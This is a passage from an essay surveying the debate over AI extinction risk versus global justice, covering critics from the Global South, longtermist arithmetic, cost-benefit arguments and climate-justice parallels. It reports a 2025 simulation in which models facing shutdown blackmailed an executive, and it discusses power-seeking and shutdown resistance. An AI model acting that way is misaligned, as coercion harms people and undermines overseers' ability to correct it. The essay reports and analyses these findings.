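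Ord tries to avoid this problem by leaving "potential" open. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to a potential without some idea of what it is. They also point out that Ord counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, meaning a permanent return to life without agriculture, as an existential catastrophe. Oddly, it would then be an existential catastrophe if all of humanity ended up living by hunting and gathering, but not if a people who live that way today were destroyed.

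Their criticism is much weaker against the narrower idea of extinction. They accept that people with very different moral views have reasons to avoid extinction, and that the serious disagreement is over which futures are worth protecting. They therefore recommend studying the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of the long-term future. A critic who agrees with them can object to the idea of "existential risk", but will find little to object to in the 2023 statement, which mentioned only extinction.

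### Worlds that have already ended

In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) ask, "Whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" They examine popular writing on human extinction and global catastrophe, much of it by scientists and journalists, and conclude that its real concern is "securing white futures". They contrast this writing with visions of the future by Black and Indigenous writers and other people of colour, which they find more just.

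One of Mitchell and Chaudhury's examples shows the risk of reading motives into a text. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that underground refuges might protect humanity from extinction, and that it might make sense to stock them with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers", who could survive without industry. Mitchell and Chaudhury took this as a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour. Hanson replied in *Bizarre accusations* that he meant to hire such people with their consent, and that he didn't much care what race the survivors were. His reply is more convincing, because nothing in the passage calls for coercion. But a milder criticism still applies, because his plan treats the hunter-gatherers as useful for beginning the long return to farming and industry, and doesn't consider the value of their own way of life.

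The philosopher Kyle Whyte bases a similar criticism on history. Whyte (2019) points out in *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* that the Indigenous peoples of North America have already lived through at least one ecological catastrophe caused by other people. In the nineteenth century the United States forced some Potawatomi, including Whyte's ancestors, to move about 1,000 miles south from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, where they had to adapt quickly to an unfamiliar ecosystem and climate. Whyte adds in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* that some Indigenous people see the present as already dystopian. Stories that put the disaster in the future can erase people who have already lived through one.

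Hudson (2021), writing from within the climate justice movement, says in *The End of the World, for Whom?* that what so many people fear losing "is not a world that we have ever had full access to".

These writers mostly have climate change in mind, so applying their argument to AI takes some care. Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, sums up their shared charge as "false universalism", meaning that prosperous people present their own fears as everyone's. Yet Davidson defends talk of the end of the world when it comes from the oppressed, because it can clarify their situation and open up new political possibilities, and rejects it when it comes from the powerful. That test counts against a warning about AI from the head of an AI company, but the warning could still be accurate, because the test concerns only its political worth.

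### Three cases from the Global South

Singh and Vale apply the argument directly to AI in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*. They claim that people in the Global South already face risks from AI "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those that writers on superintelligence predict. They wrote the essay for a series run by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies AI's effects on society. The essay's most recent evidence dates from 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

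Their military case is about weapons that can choose or attack targets with little human control. They argue that rich countries develop and operate most of these weapons and use them mainly against people in poorer countries. They cite American and Israeli operations in the Middle East and Africa, reports of civilian deaths going back to 2012, and a United Nations panel that reported the use of "fire, forget and find" weapons in Libya against retreating forces and supply convoys.

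The economic argument is that companies moved work to poorer countries because labour there was cheap, and may take it away once machines cost less. Call-centre staff in the Philippines are the main example. Singh and Vale argue that many post-colonial states have weak safety nets, so losing an income can threaten a person's survival.

These critics describe AI as a chain that begins with mining in the Global South and ends with electronic waste, much of which rich countries send back to it. Underfunded regulators can do little to limit the environmental damage, which may eventually force people to migrate.

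All this is evidence of unequal and sometimes deadly harm, but not that AI has destroyed a population or is about to. The targets in the Libyan report were military, and mass unemployment in the Philippines could be terrible without ending Filipino society. Singh and Vale suggest that such harms might add up to something existential, but they don't explain how.

Singh and Vale's more original argument uses Bostrom's own categories against him. Bostrom uses the term "flawed realization" for a future in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Suppose humanity avoids a hostile superintelligence, or even builds a benevolent one, but in doing so causes ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable people. Singh and Vale propose that this should count as a flawed realization, and therefore as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's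 account.

Bostrom's definition requires the misery to be irremediable, so a century of poverty that later generations ended wouldn't qualify. The misery would also have to make the future dismal, and whether it does depends on how one adds up well-being. If most people flourished while one region suffered, a total utilitarian could still judge the future a great success, while a sufficientarian, who asks whether everyone has enough, could call it a failure. So the argument works only for someone who already cares about distribution, but it shows that Bostrom's category can't be applied without taking a side on whether distribution matters.

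### The same hazard in two places

Singh and Vale support their view with an idea from disaster research, which Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, first applied to existential risk in 2018:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the source of the harm. Exposure is the extent to which people and things are in its way, and vulnerability is whatever makes them likely to be harmed when it reaches them.

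Suppose equally strong earthquakes strike two towns of the same size. The first has reinforced buildings, a warning system and several food stores, and it suffers little more than broken glass. The second has badly built houses and one granary. The houses fall on their occupants, the granary collapses, and famine follows. The hazard and exposure are the same in both towns, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from vulnerability. Cooke, who uses a similar village in an introduction to disaster research for effective altruists, warns against putting numbers into the formula, which serves as a reminder that a disaster has several causes and that people can intervene at more than one of them.

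The example shows why the formula would appeal to someone concerned about justice. Poverty and colonial history have little effect on an earthquake's strength, but they strongly influence who lives in badly built houses. Similarly, an AI system that replaces clerks could be a nuisance in a country with generous unemployment benefits and a calamity in one without them.

However, Liu and colleagues use the formula for a different purpose. They largely agree with Bostrom that the outcome to avoid is a catastrophe for humanity as a whole, but they object that researchers have studied too few of the routes to it. Singh and Vale apply the formula to particular populations instead. Jecker and colleagues also mention it, as a guide to reducing the existential risk from AI itself.

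Liu and colleagues also concede that some hazards are so enormous that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that makes the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. An AI system that could and would kill everyone might belong in the same class, since even the rich would have no protection. The formula is therefore most useful to the critics for disasters that leave survivors, where survival depends on wealth.

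### Slow catastrophes

Part of the complaint is that sudden risks get more attention than gradual ones. *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (Kuhlemann, 2019) divides global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. In Cooke's summary, a sexy risk fits neatly within one or a few academic disciplines, strikes suddenly and involves advanced technology as cause or cure. Asteroid strikes and hostile AI takeovers are examples. An unsexy risk crosses disciplines, builds up gradually while people adjust their idea of what is normal, and comes mainly from human behaviour. *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (Kuhlemann, 2019), a talk on the same theme, adds that sexy risks get more resources and air time, although unsexy ones may be more urgent.

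Singh and Vale borrow this distinction and describe the real hazards facing the South as "neither neat nor sexy". That description fits electronic waste well but their military case badly, since killer robots are technological, sudden and very easy to picture. Kuhlemann is also an awkward ally for them. Kuhlemann considers overpopulation the most neglected risk, and populations are growing fastest in some of the world's poorest countries. A campaign against overpopulation could easily end up blaming the people Singh and Vale want to protect.

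Kasirzadeh offers a better account of slow danger from AI. Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", and most writers on superintelligence have imagined something like it. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes an accumulative hypothesis alongside it. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken the institutions societies depend on until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

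To illustrate it, she imagines the world in 2040. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and AI has taken over much of the work people used to do. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. A government that has lost the public's trust, for example, will struggle to manage mass unemployment. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the combined effect can be irreversible.

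*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI can make an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing one. War between great powers is the standard example of such a risk factor, since it may lead to the use of nuclear weapons or the invention of worse ones. The paper suggests that AI already contributes to rivalry between states and to state surveillance, and that neither effect requires human-level AI.

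These proposals would bring many present harms into the study of existential risk, and they weaken Hinton's contrast between his worries and Gebru's, but they give the critics only part of what they want. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path still ends in a global collapse, so it excludes a harm that ruins one country and spreads no further. The critics hold that the suffering of a displaced worker in Manila matters because it happens to that worker, but on this reasoning it matters to the study of existential risk only because it might contribute to a global collapse.

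### Ubuntu and the community of the unborn

Jecker and colleagues trace part of the problem to moral theory. They call the utilitarianism behind much longtermist thinking characteristically Western and point out that many traditions elsewhere start from people's ties to one another. A theory based only on creating the most good may undervalue a society in which being good means helping one's community.

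Ubuntu, an ethical outlook from southern Africa, is a well-known tradition of this kind. It is often summarized as the idea that a person is a person through other persons. If that is right, destroying a community is a distinct kind of loss, and a count of deaths leaves out much of what is bad about it, because the survivors also lose the relationships that made them who they are. Related ideas of African solidarity, which give a neighbour in need a strong claim to help, also seem to support the critics.

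In some versions of ubuntu, the community also includes the dead and those not yet born. The living then owe something to their descendants, and human extinction would betray the whole line, leaving nobody to remember the ancestors or succeed them. Someone who believes this might have more reason to fear extinction than a European philosopher with a person-affecting view.

Accepting a duty to keep a community going wouldn't make someone a longtermist. That duty is different from a duty to fill the future with as many happy people as possible, and it needn't allow trillions of possible people to outweigh a hungry neighbour. African thinkers also disagree about what ubuntu requires. Still, ubuntu gives critics a better objection to treating lives as quantities to add up, though they can't cite it against concern for the future in general.

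### Do the critics need the word "existential"?

A catastrophe can be as bad as possible for each of its victims without being extinction, so the critics might drop the word "extinction" and ask only that every person's life count equally. Suppose one danger is certain to kill a people of one million unless somebody acts, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8.1 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 for the first and 810,000 for the second. If both are equally easy to prevent, counting lives equally gives priority to the first, even though the second could kill far more people.

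If the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, the second figure becomes 8.1 million and the order reverses. Equal weight therefore can't guarantee the ranking the critics want. It also doesn't support Singh and Vale's claim that the present risks are of "equivalent magnitude", which would need estimates that their essay doesn't give.

These critics have a practical reason for wanting the word "existential" anyway. They note that the people who set the agenda influence which problems receive the limited research money, and that the label attracts it. The deeper reason is that when a people is destroyed, a language and a way of life may be lost too, a loss beyond the individual deaths. Many who fear extinction reason the same way about humanity. They say extinction would be worse than eight billion separate deaths because it would also end everything people have been building together. Anyone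 who accepts that argument for humanity needs a reason to reject it, on a smaller scale, for a single people.

Extinction is usually treated separately from other catastrophes because it rules out recovery. After even a terrible disaster, survivors can rebuild, remember the dead and demand compensation, and later generations may do better. Extinction leaves nobody to do any of this. Bostrom's definition of existential risk is based on this difference, which is real and which a looser use of the term would hide.

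The critics answer that many past losses were never recovered. If every member of a people dies, the later flourishing of other peoples is no recovery for them. Even when some survive, the outcome can be mixed. The Potawatomi have living descendants, but nothing can give those who were forced south the lives they would have led by the Great Lakes. The claim that humanity recovered from colonial violence is about the species, and it may be false of the people who suffered that violence.

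Both sides can be right. A loss can be permanent for one people and still be smaller than extinction, which would inflict the same kind of loss on every people at once, including those who have already survived the end of one world. Their history gives them a strong claim to receive help with the harms they face now, and they also have a great deal to lose if the warnings about extinction are true.

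## Defenders who put extinction first

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, argues in *The case for reducing existential risks* that "our first priority should be to survive", even ahead of helping the poor. Its reason is that a civilisation can solve its other problems only if it survives.

Defenders give two independent arguments for putting extinction first. One is based on all the people who might live in the future and the other only on people alive now, so a person can reject the first and accept the second.

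### The people who could come after

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first would kill about 8 billion people and the second about 80 million more, a death toll only about 1% higher. Parfit thought the second war many times worse. Survivors of the first could rebuild, even if it took centuries, but the second would prevent every later life. The philosopher David Thorstad retells the comparison in *High risk, low reward*, then criticises the conclusions others have drawn from it.

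Those conclusions rest on a multiplication:

expected lives saved = reduction in the probability of extinction × number of possible future lives

Bostrom supplied the best-known figures. He supposed that Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. He called this estimate conservative because it leaves out settlement in space and minds that run on computers. Reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

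Counting future lives can make reducing extinction risk look far more cost-effective than ordinary charity. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save one person from malaria. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per life saved, counting future lives. At that price, $5,000 would save about 36,000 people.

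Ord and MacAskill also appeal to justice, describing future people as a neglected majority with no voice in decisions that affect them. Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister, makes the point in economic terms in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). He calls the unborn "unrepresented stakeholders" who can't vote, buy insurance, sue for damages or pay anyone to protect them, and for this reason he calls human extinction the ultimate market failure. Critics who ask whose losses count therefore face the same question, since they seem to leave out the largest and least powerful group.

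The reply works well for climate change or public debt, where later people will exist and suffer from decisions they had no part in. It works less well for extinction, because the people without a voice would never exist, and Jecker and colleagues deny that this wrongs them. A defender who wants to argue on their behalf needs the impersonal view, which counts lives that would otherwise never begin. Leigh says the unborn are stakeholders only if one gives their welfare some weight.

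### Thorstad's corrections to the arithmetic

Thorstad grants that future lives count fully but argues that the calculations are still wrong. The first mistake is to treat extinction as a risk humanity faces only once. Over a billion years, humanity would face some risk of extinction in each of ten million centuries. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep the risk to about two in a million per century. Ord puts the risk for this century at one in six. Bostrom's tiny reduction in the risk over humanity's whole future therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, and people alive now have little control over the risk a million years from now.

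The second mistake is to ignore background risk. Humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe this century and still die out in the next from another cause. If each century holds v lives and carries a risk r, the expected number of future lives is v(1 − r)/r. Lowering only this century's risk by an amount f then saves fv/r lives. The results below use Bostrom's figures of a billion lives per century and a risk reduction of 1 in 100 million.

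| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future lives | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| None after this century | 10¹⁶ | 100 million |
| 0.1% | about 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| 1% | about 100 billion | 1,000 |
| 20% | 4 billion | 50 |

In the table, the case for preventing extinction does not get stronger as the danger rises, contrary to a common intuition. If the danger is permanent, a higher risk leaves fewer future lives to save. On the same model, halving this century's risk is worth the same whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing it completely is worth only one extra century of human life.

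The correction can change practical decisions. Thorstad reworks a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. In one version of the original estimate, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the total risk is 20% per century and the programme affects only this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

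The third mistake is to assume, as defenders tend to, that humanity will fill whatever space it has. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries and are falling elsewhere. Demographers calculate that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. In that case, wars and famines in the coming decades could have a tenth or a hundredth of extinction's effect on the number of future lives, so they matter more than longtermists usually allow. This gives the critics some support, but projections over many centuries are fragile, and Thorstad accepts that this one could be wrong.

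### Will the danger pass?

Defenders can avoid most of this if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be much safer. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and thinks it is the best way to rescue their argument, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Suppose the risk is now 20% per century and an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.1% per century, the action is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the risk falls only to 1%, the action is worth 1.6 centuries. And if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the action is worth a tenth of a century, because humanity probably won't survive until the safe period anyway.

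Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for the weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Risk might fall because humanity grows wiser. Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad replies that the trends people cite are far too weak to cut risk by a factor of hundreds. Risk might also fall because richer societies spend more on protection as extra consumption matters less to them. In a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, this spending eventually drives risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas most of the feared risks come from new technology.

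Thorstad sets aside a third possibility, that AI itself might end the danger by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This is a serious omission in a debate about AI, since a well-behaved superintelligence is probably the main reason anyone would expect risk to fall so far so soon.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum reply, mentions an estimate of 10⁵² possible future lives. Totals this large make the argument for putting extinction first hard to defeat by correcting the calculations. Even with Bostrom's smaller figure of 10¹⁶, a 1% chance that humanity becomes permanently safe after this century makes the tiny reduction in risk he considers worth a million lives. Thorstad's corrections therefore defeat the argument only for someone who is nearly certain that the danger will continue, or who refuses to let small chances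 of vast futures decide what to do. Many people do refuse, and they consider this kind of reasoning fanatical.

### A longtermist case against a single priority

Bostrom wrote that for some utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, accepts that the long-term future matters most but rejects this rule. Its main example is a world in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of the future by 5%.

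If a future without the government is worth 100, the 1% chance of extinction lowers its expected value to 99. The future with the government has no risk of extinction but is worth only 95. The government is still the better choice under Bostrom's rule, which ranks options only by their chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The rule would be safe to follow if nearly all futures were either excellent or almost worthless, and survival determined which we got. The Forethought paper examines several reasons for believing this and finds none convincing. For instance, societies that survive might all converge on something close to the best future, but an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. Different groups might also divide up the resources of space, and some would use them much better than others.

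The paper therefore recommends work on matters that this century could settle permanently, such as who holds power and what rights digital minds have. It suggests ensuring that no single country or company dominates the institutions that govern advanced AI. Critics concerned with justice want much the same, but they object to concentrated power because it wrongs the people without it, whereas the paper's concern is that it could make the whole future worse. The paper does not call for moving money to malaria nets. It still considers reducing existential risk important, and its rival priorities are also about the distant future.

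### Counting only people alive now

Extinction would kill the poor as well as the rich, and people can want to prevent it without a theory about unborn people. Shulman and Thornley argue the second point in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the same cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety. They think the argument from future people goes too far, because a government that followed it could end up cutting pensions and medical care to pay for minuscule reductions in risk, and would lose the support of most voters.

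They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% for the next decade if the risk is the same in every decade. Since such an event would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

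The proposed remedy is a package of measures that includes better vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A reduction of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
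2. The Department of Transportation bases the value of a statistical life on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Its lowest figure, $7 million, makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
3. The benefit arrives later than the cost, so they discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

The package passes the cost-benefit test, and about 80% of the years of life it would save would go to Americans already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, its benefits are over 20 times its costs.

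Leigh reports a similar result from the economist Charles Jones, who asked how much society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI. In some versions of Jones's model, society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year even if future generations are given no weight. In his main version for purely selfish people, the figure is above 8%. Leigh attributes the shortfall in actual spending partly to survival being a global public good. A country that makes AI safer also protects every other country, so each has a reason to wait for others to pay.

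Shulman and Thornley also claim that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strictly longtermist one. The best precautions already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each precaution leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation. The total risk is 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but halving the other afterwards removes only a quarter of a point. The main exception is shelters where a few survivors could restart civilisation, because these do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund shelters only as far as citizens are willing to pay, and $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion.

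This is a good argument for spending more to prevent catastrophes, but not for putting extinction first. If only present people count, Parfit's second war is just 1% worse than the first, and extinction has no special status. Nuclear war becomes a higher priority, because Ord thinks a full-scale war is about fifty times as likely as one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Pandemics gain even more priority. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI. This spending would give critics who want more protection against pandemics most of what they ask for.

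The calculation is also less informative about the poor than its moral appeal suggests. It counts only American lives and treats the safety of everyone else as a bonus. It assumes that everyone is equally likely to die, although wealth would probably affect who survived a famine after a nuclear war. It also uses Ord's 10% for AI as the chance of at least 5 billion deaths, but Ord's figure covers any existential catastrophe, including a takeover that leaves most people alive. Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded work on AI risk, which is relevant to Jecker and colleagues' test for conflicts of interest.

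### The size of the risk and the price of reducing it

If future people get little weight, only the second argument holds. Its case for work on AI depends on how large the risk is and how much it costs to reduce. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, spending $10 billion on AI safety is worth it to Americans if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate implies a risk from AI of about 1% per decade, so the money would need to remove only about 1/700 of that risk. If the true risk is a hundred times smaller, the money would need to remove about 15% of it. If it is a thousand times smaller, even eliminating it would not be worth $10 billion.

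Thorstad doubts that the risk is high. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* he examines the common argument that capable AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He points out that money would help with most people's goals too, yet few people rob banks, because they also care about other things. To threaten humanity, AI systems would have to be willing to permanently disempower everyone to gain power. A system whose goals are slightly wrong, such as one that overvalues green tea, need not go that far.

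The best-known mathematical result on the subject, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, shows that if one shuffles the values an agent assigns to different outcomes, most of the shuffled versions favour keeping options open over being shut down. This doesn't close the gap because, as Thorstad replies, it reveals little about an agent whose training gave it particular values. Similarly, someone who helps an old lady across the street isn't lucky to have avoided the many possible sets of values that favour robbing her.

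His evidence about actual systems is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model may not act as it says it would. Leigh describes a 2025 simulation by Anthropic in which a model managing a company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair, and most other leading models usually did the same. Blackmail in a simulation is very different from taking over the world, so Thorstad's distinction still stands. However, the weakness of an argument for a high risk doesn't show that the risk is low, and the second case can succeed even if the risk is well below Ord's estimate.

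The cost of reducing the risk is even less certain. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining many worlds that fit the present evidence and judging that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That judgment may be right, but it isn't a measurement, and it covers the whole package, not the AI research alone.

An American cost-benefit test is also much easier to pass than a comparison with bed nets, since the test accepts a cost of $7 million per life saved and bed nets save a life for about $5,000. If the whole package has a 0.1% chance of preventing 5 billion deaths, it costs about $80,000 per life saved worldwide. To match bed nets, the $10 billion of AI work would have to save 2 million lives in expectation, which means removing about 4% of a risk of 1% per decade. Someone who thinks AI safety research can do that has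 a reason to fund it before malaria prevention, even if they give no weight to future people.

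## Those who treat AI catastrophe as a matter of global justice

Another group accepts that AI might kill everyone and objects to how the danger arises. A few companies in a few countries are building the most powerful systems, and most of the people they endanger have no say. If the work goes well, those companies and countries can expect most of the gains. On this view, preventing an AI catastrophe is part of global justice, so nobody has to choose between caring about extinction and caring about the poor.

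The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives figures for this concentration. The panel's 40 members come from every region of the world, and Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair it. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models, so companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions about governing AI.

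These figures don't split neatly between rich and poor countries. Europe and Japan are among those that share the remaining 10% of computing power, and China is much poorer per person than either. According to the panel, most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. Still, money and powerful allies give rich outsiders more influence over the builders than poor ones have, and better protection against any disaster that leaves survivors.

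### Climate change as the model

*Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (Jones 2023) makes the general case for studying catastrophe and justice together. The title refers to the habit of looking for the causes of catastrophe in individuals and small groups, who might leak a virus from a laboratory by mistake or release one on purpose. Natalie Jones illustrates this habit with the work of the astronomer Martin Rees. She accepts that both dangers are real but wants researchers to look as well at the economic and legal systems in which people act. She argues that anyone who leaves out global justice misunderstands the risks and will choose worse remedies.

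Jones uses climate change as an example. Between 1751 and 2017, the United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions, the European Union and the United Kingdom produced another 22%, and Africa produced about 3%. Yet lower-income countries are the most vulnerable to a warmer climate and have the least money to adapt. Jones criticizes writers on catastrophic risk for overlooking this. Ord, for instance, describes climate change as "the aggregation of small effects from the choices of everyone in the world".

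Describing climate change as a failure of coordination among equals affects which solutions researchers consider. The obvious remedy is then for everyone to emit less, but Jones points to obstacles that this description leaves out. By 2019 developing countries' debts had reached 170% of their GDP, and an indebted country often has to borrow again to rebuild after a storm. Foreign companies can also use investment treaties to challenge carbon taxes. Jones therefore treats debt relief and changes to investment law as climate policies. She adds that climate measures can also do harm. Hydroelectric reservoirs have driven poor communities from their homes in many countries, and demand for ethanol fuel has raised food prices.

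International law deals with unequal blame through the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which countries adopted in the 1992 climate convention. Under this principle, every country has a duty to act, but developed countries must take the lead. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for a fixed list of industrialised countries and none for the others. That list soon looked outdated, at least to richer countries, as the economies of China, Brazil and South Africa grew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires a pledge from every country, though poorer countries can make the size of their pledges conditional on outside help.

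Jones thinks rich countries delayed climate action by treating fairness as an obstacle to it. They pressed everyone to cut emissions without offering poorer countries money or technology. Poorer countries refused, and thirty years of disagreement followed. She argues that governments can still address fairness from the start when dealing with newer dangers.

Jones lists AI among the risks that need similar research but doesn't do that research. Her evidence also can't support the claim for every kind of catastrophe. People don't cause asteroid impacts, for example, so global injustice doesn't help explain them, although it would affect who reached a shelter.

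### How far the parallel holds for AI

AI is closer to climate change than to an asteroid, because identifiable people create the danger. In other respects the comparison is less exact.

| | Climate change | Extinction risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes it | The United States, the EU and the UK produced nearly half of past emissions | The United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters |
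| Who is exposed | Everyone, but poorer countries most | Everyone equally, if nobody survives |
| Timing | Harm is under way and growing | The harm may never happen |
| Whose agreement a solution needs | Nearly all large economies, including poorer ones | Mainly the countries with leading developers, for now |
| What countries could share out | A limited amount of further emissions | No obvious equivalent |

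Unequal exposure to harm is central to climate justice, but an AI disaster exposes people unequally only if it leaves survivors. The United Nations panel considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because countries there have less capacity to limit the damage. AI models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so their safeguards are weakest for many of the people who had the least part in designing them.

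Jones's warning about deadlock applies less to AI. A climate treaty without India would fail, which gives India bargaining power. But the United States and China could stop most of the riskiest AI work now without the agreement of Kenya or Peru. Poorer countries would gain bargaining power only if the ability to build dangerous systems spread to them.

AI differs most from climate change in what a fair division would look like. Some climate negotiators want to give each country emission rights in proportion to its population, which can be done while keeping total emissions safe. But an equal right to train the most powerful AI systems would increase the number of developers who could make a fatal mistake. Fairness about AI therefore has to mean sharing the gains and the decisions while keeping such training to a minimum.

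Differentiated responsibilities could still be a useful principle. Countries with leading developers might accept strict testing and pay for international inspectors, while other countries had lighter duties and received help enforcing them. A fixed list of countries would go out of date even faster than Kyoto's did, so the duties would work better if they depended on a developer's computing power or capabilities.

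Such a rule would burden China, which negotiates alongside the Group of 77, the bloc that usually speaks for poorer countries. At United Nations talks on AI in Geneva in July 2026, Uruguay's delegation delivered a joint statement for the Group of 77 and China (2026). Because China is the world's second-largest AI power, this partnership may make it harder for the group's members to demand restraint from everyone who creates the risk.

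### Six reasons for poorer countries to care

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue directly that AI catastrophe is a matter of global justice in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. Cecil Abungu, one of the two lead authors, coordinates the ILINA Program, a research group, and is an affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The paper therefore comes partly from inside the field that the critics accuse of ignoring the Global South.

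Its economic argument is that automation will take away the advantage of cheap labour, on which many poorer countries have built their exports. Its argument about war starts from how common armed conflict already is in Africa, which had around 31 conflicts involving governments in 2020 and more than 50 between other armed groups in 2017. Autonomous weapons could let a small group carry out a large attack. Such groups wouldn't need to build the weapons themselves, since foreign powers are already accused of supplying drones to the warring sides in Sudan.

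Abungu and colleagues also fear that AI could help dictatorships last. AI agents could watch dissidents and censor the internet continuously. If autocrats could keep AI under control, they might also prefer it to soldiers and police, who may be more likely to refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Between 1960 and 1980, about 25 of 45 African countries came under one-party or military rule, and many countries of the Global South still have weak courts and no effective data protection law.

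Another reason is that people who trust technology and have had less schooling may be easier for AI to manipulate. A further reason is that models that learn mostly from Western data, and from people's ratings of their answers, may spread Western values. In one study the paper cites, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than its predecessor, GPT-3, and the researchers attributed the shift to training on human feedback. Both models are long obsolete, so the finding shows how such a bias can arise but not how large it is now.

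The last reason is that AI could cause mass deaths. Developers can't reliably give AI systems the goals they intend, and a system with the wrong goals might resist shutdown and seek power. In the worst case, everyone would die. Abungu and colleagues call it "particularly unjust" for technology that mainly benefits the Global North to cause mass deaths in the Global South. They add that extinction would conflict with some versions of ubuntu and with the care for future generations found in many communities' traditions.

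The other five harms would hit poorer countries harder because of weaknesses they already have. Extinction is different, because Kenya's government has as much reason to fear it as Canada's. The injustice is that Kenya had no part in deciding to take the risk and can expect little of the profit.

The argument about manipulation is the weakest of the six. Its claim that less educated people will be easier for AI to deceive is an inference from studies of misinformation, and nobody had tested it on the systems in question. The argument also counts trust in AI as a vulnerability, whether or not that trust is reasonable.

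### What leverage poorer countries have

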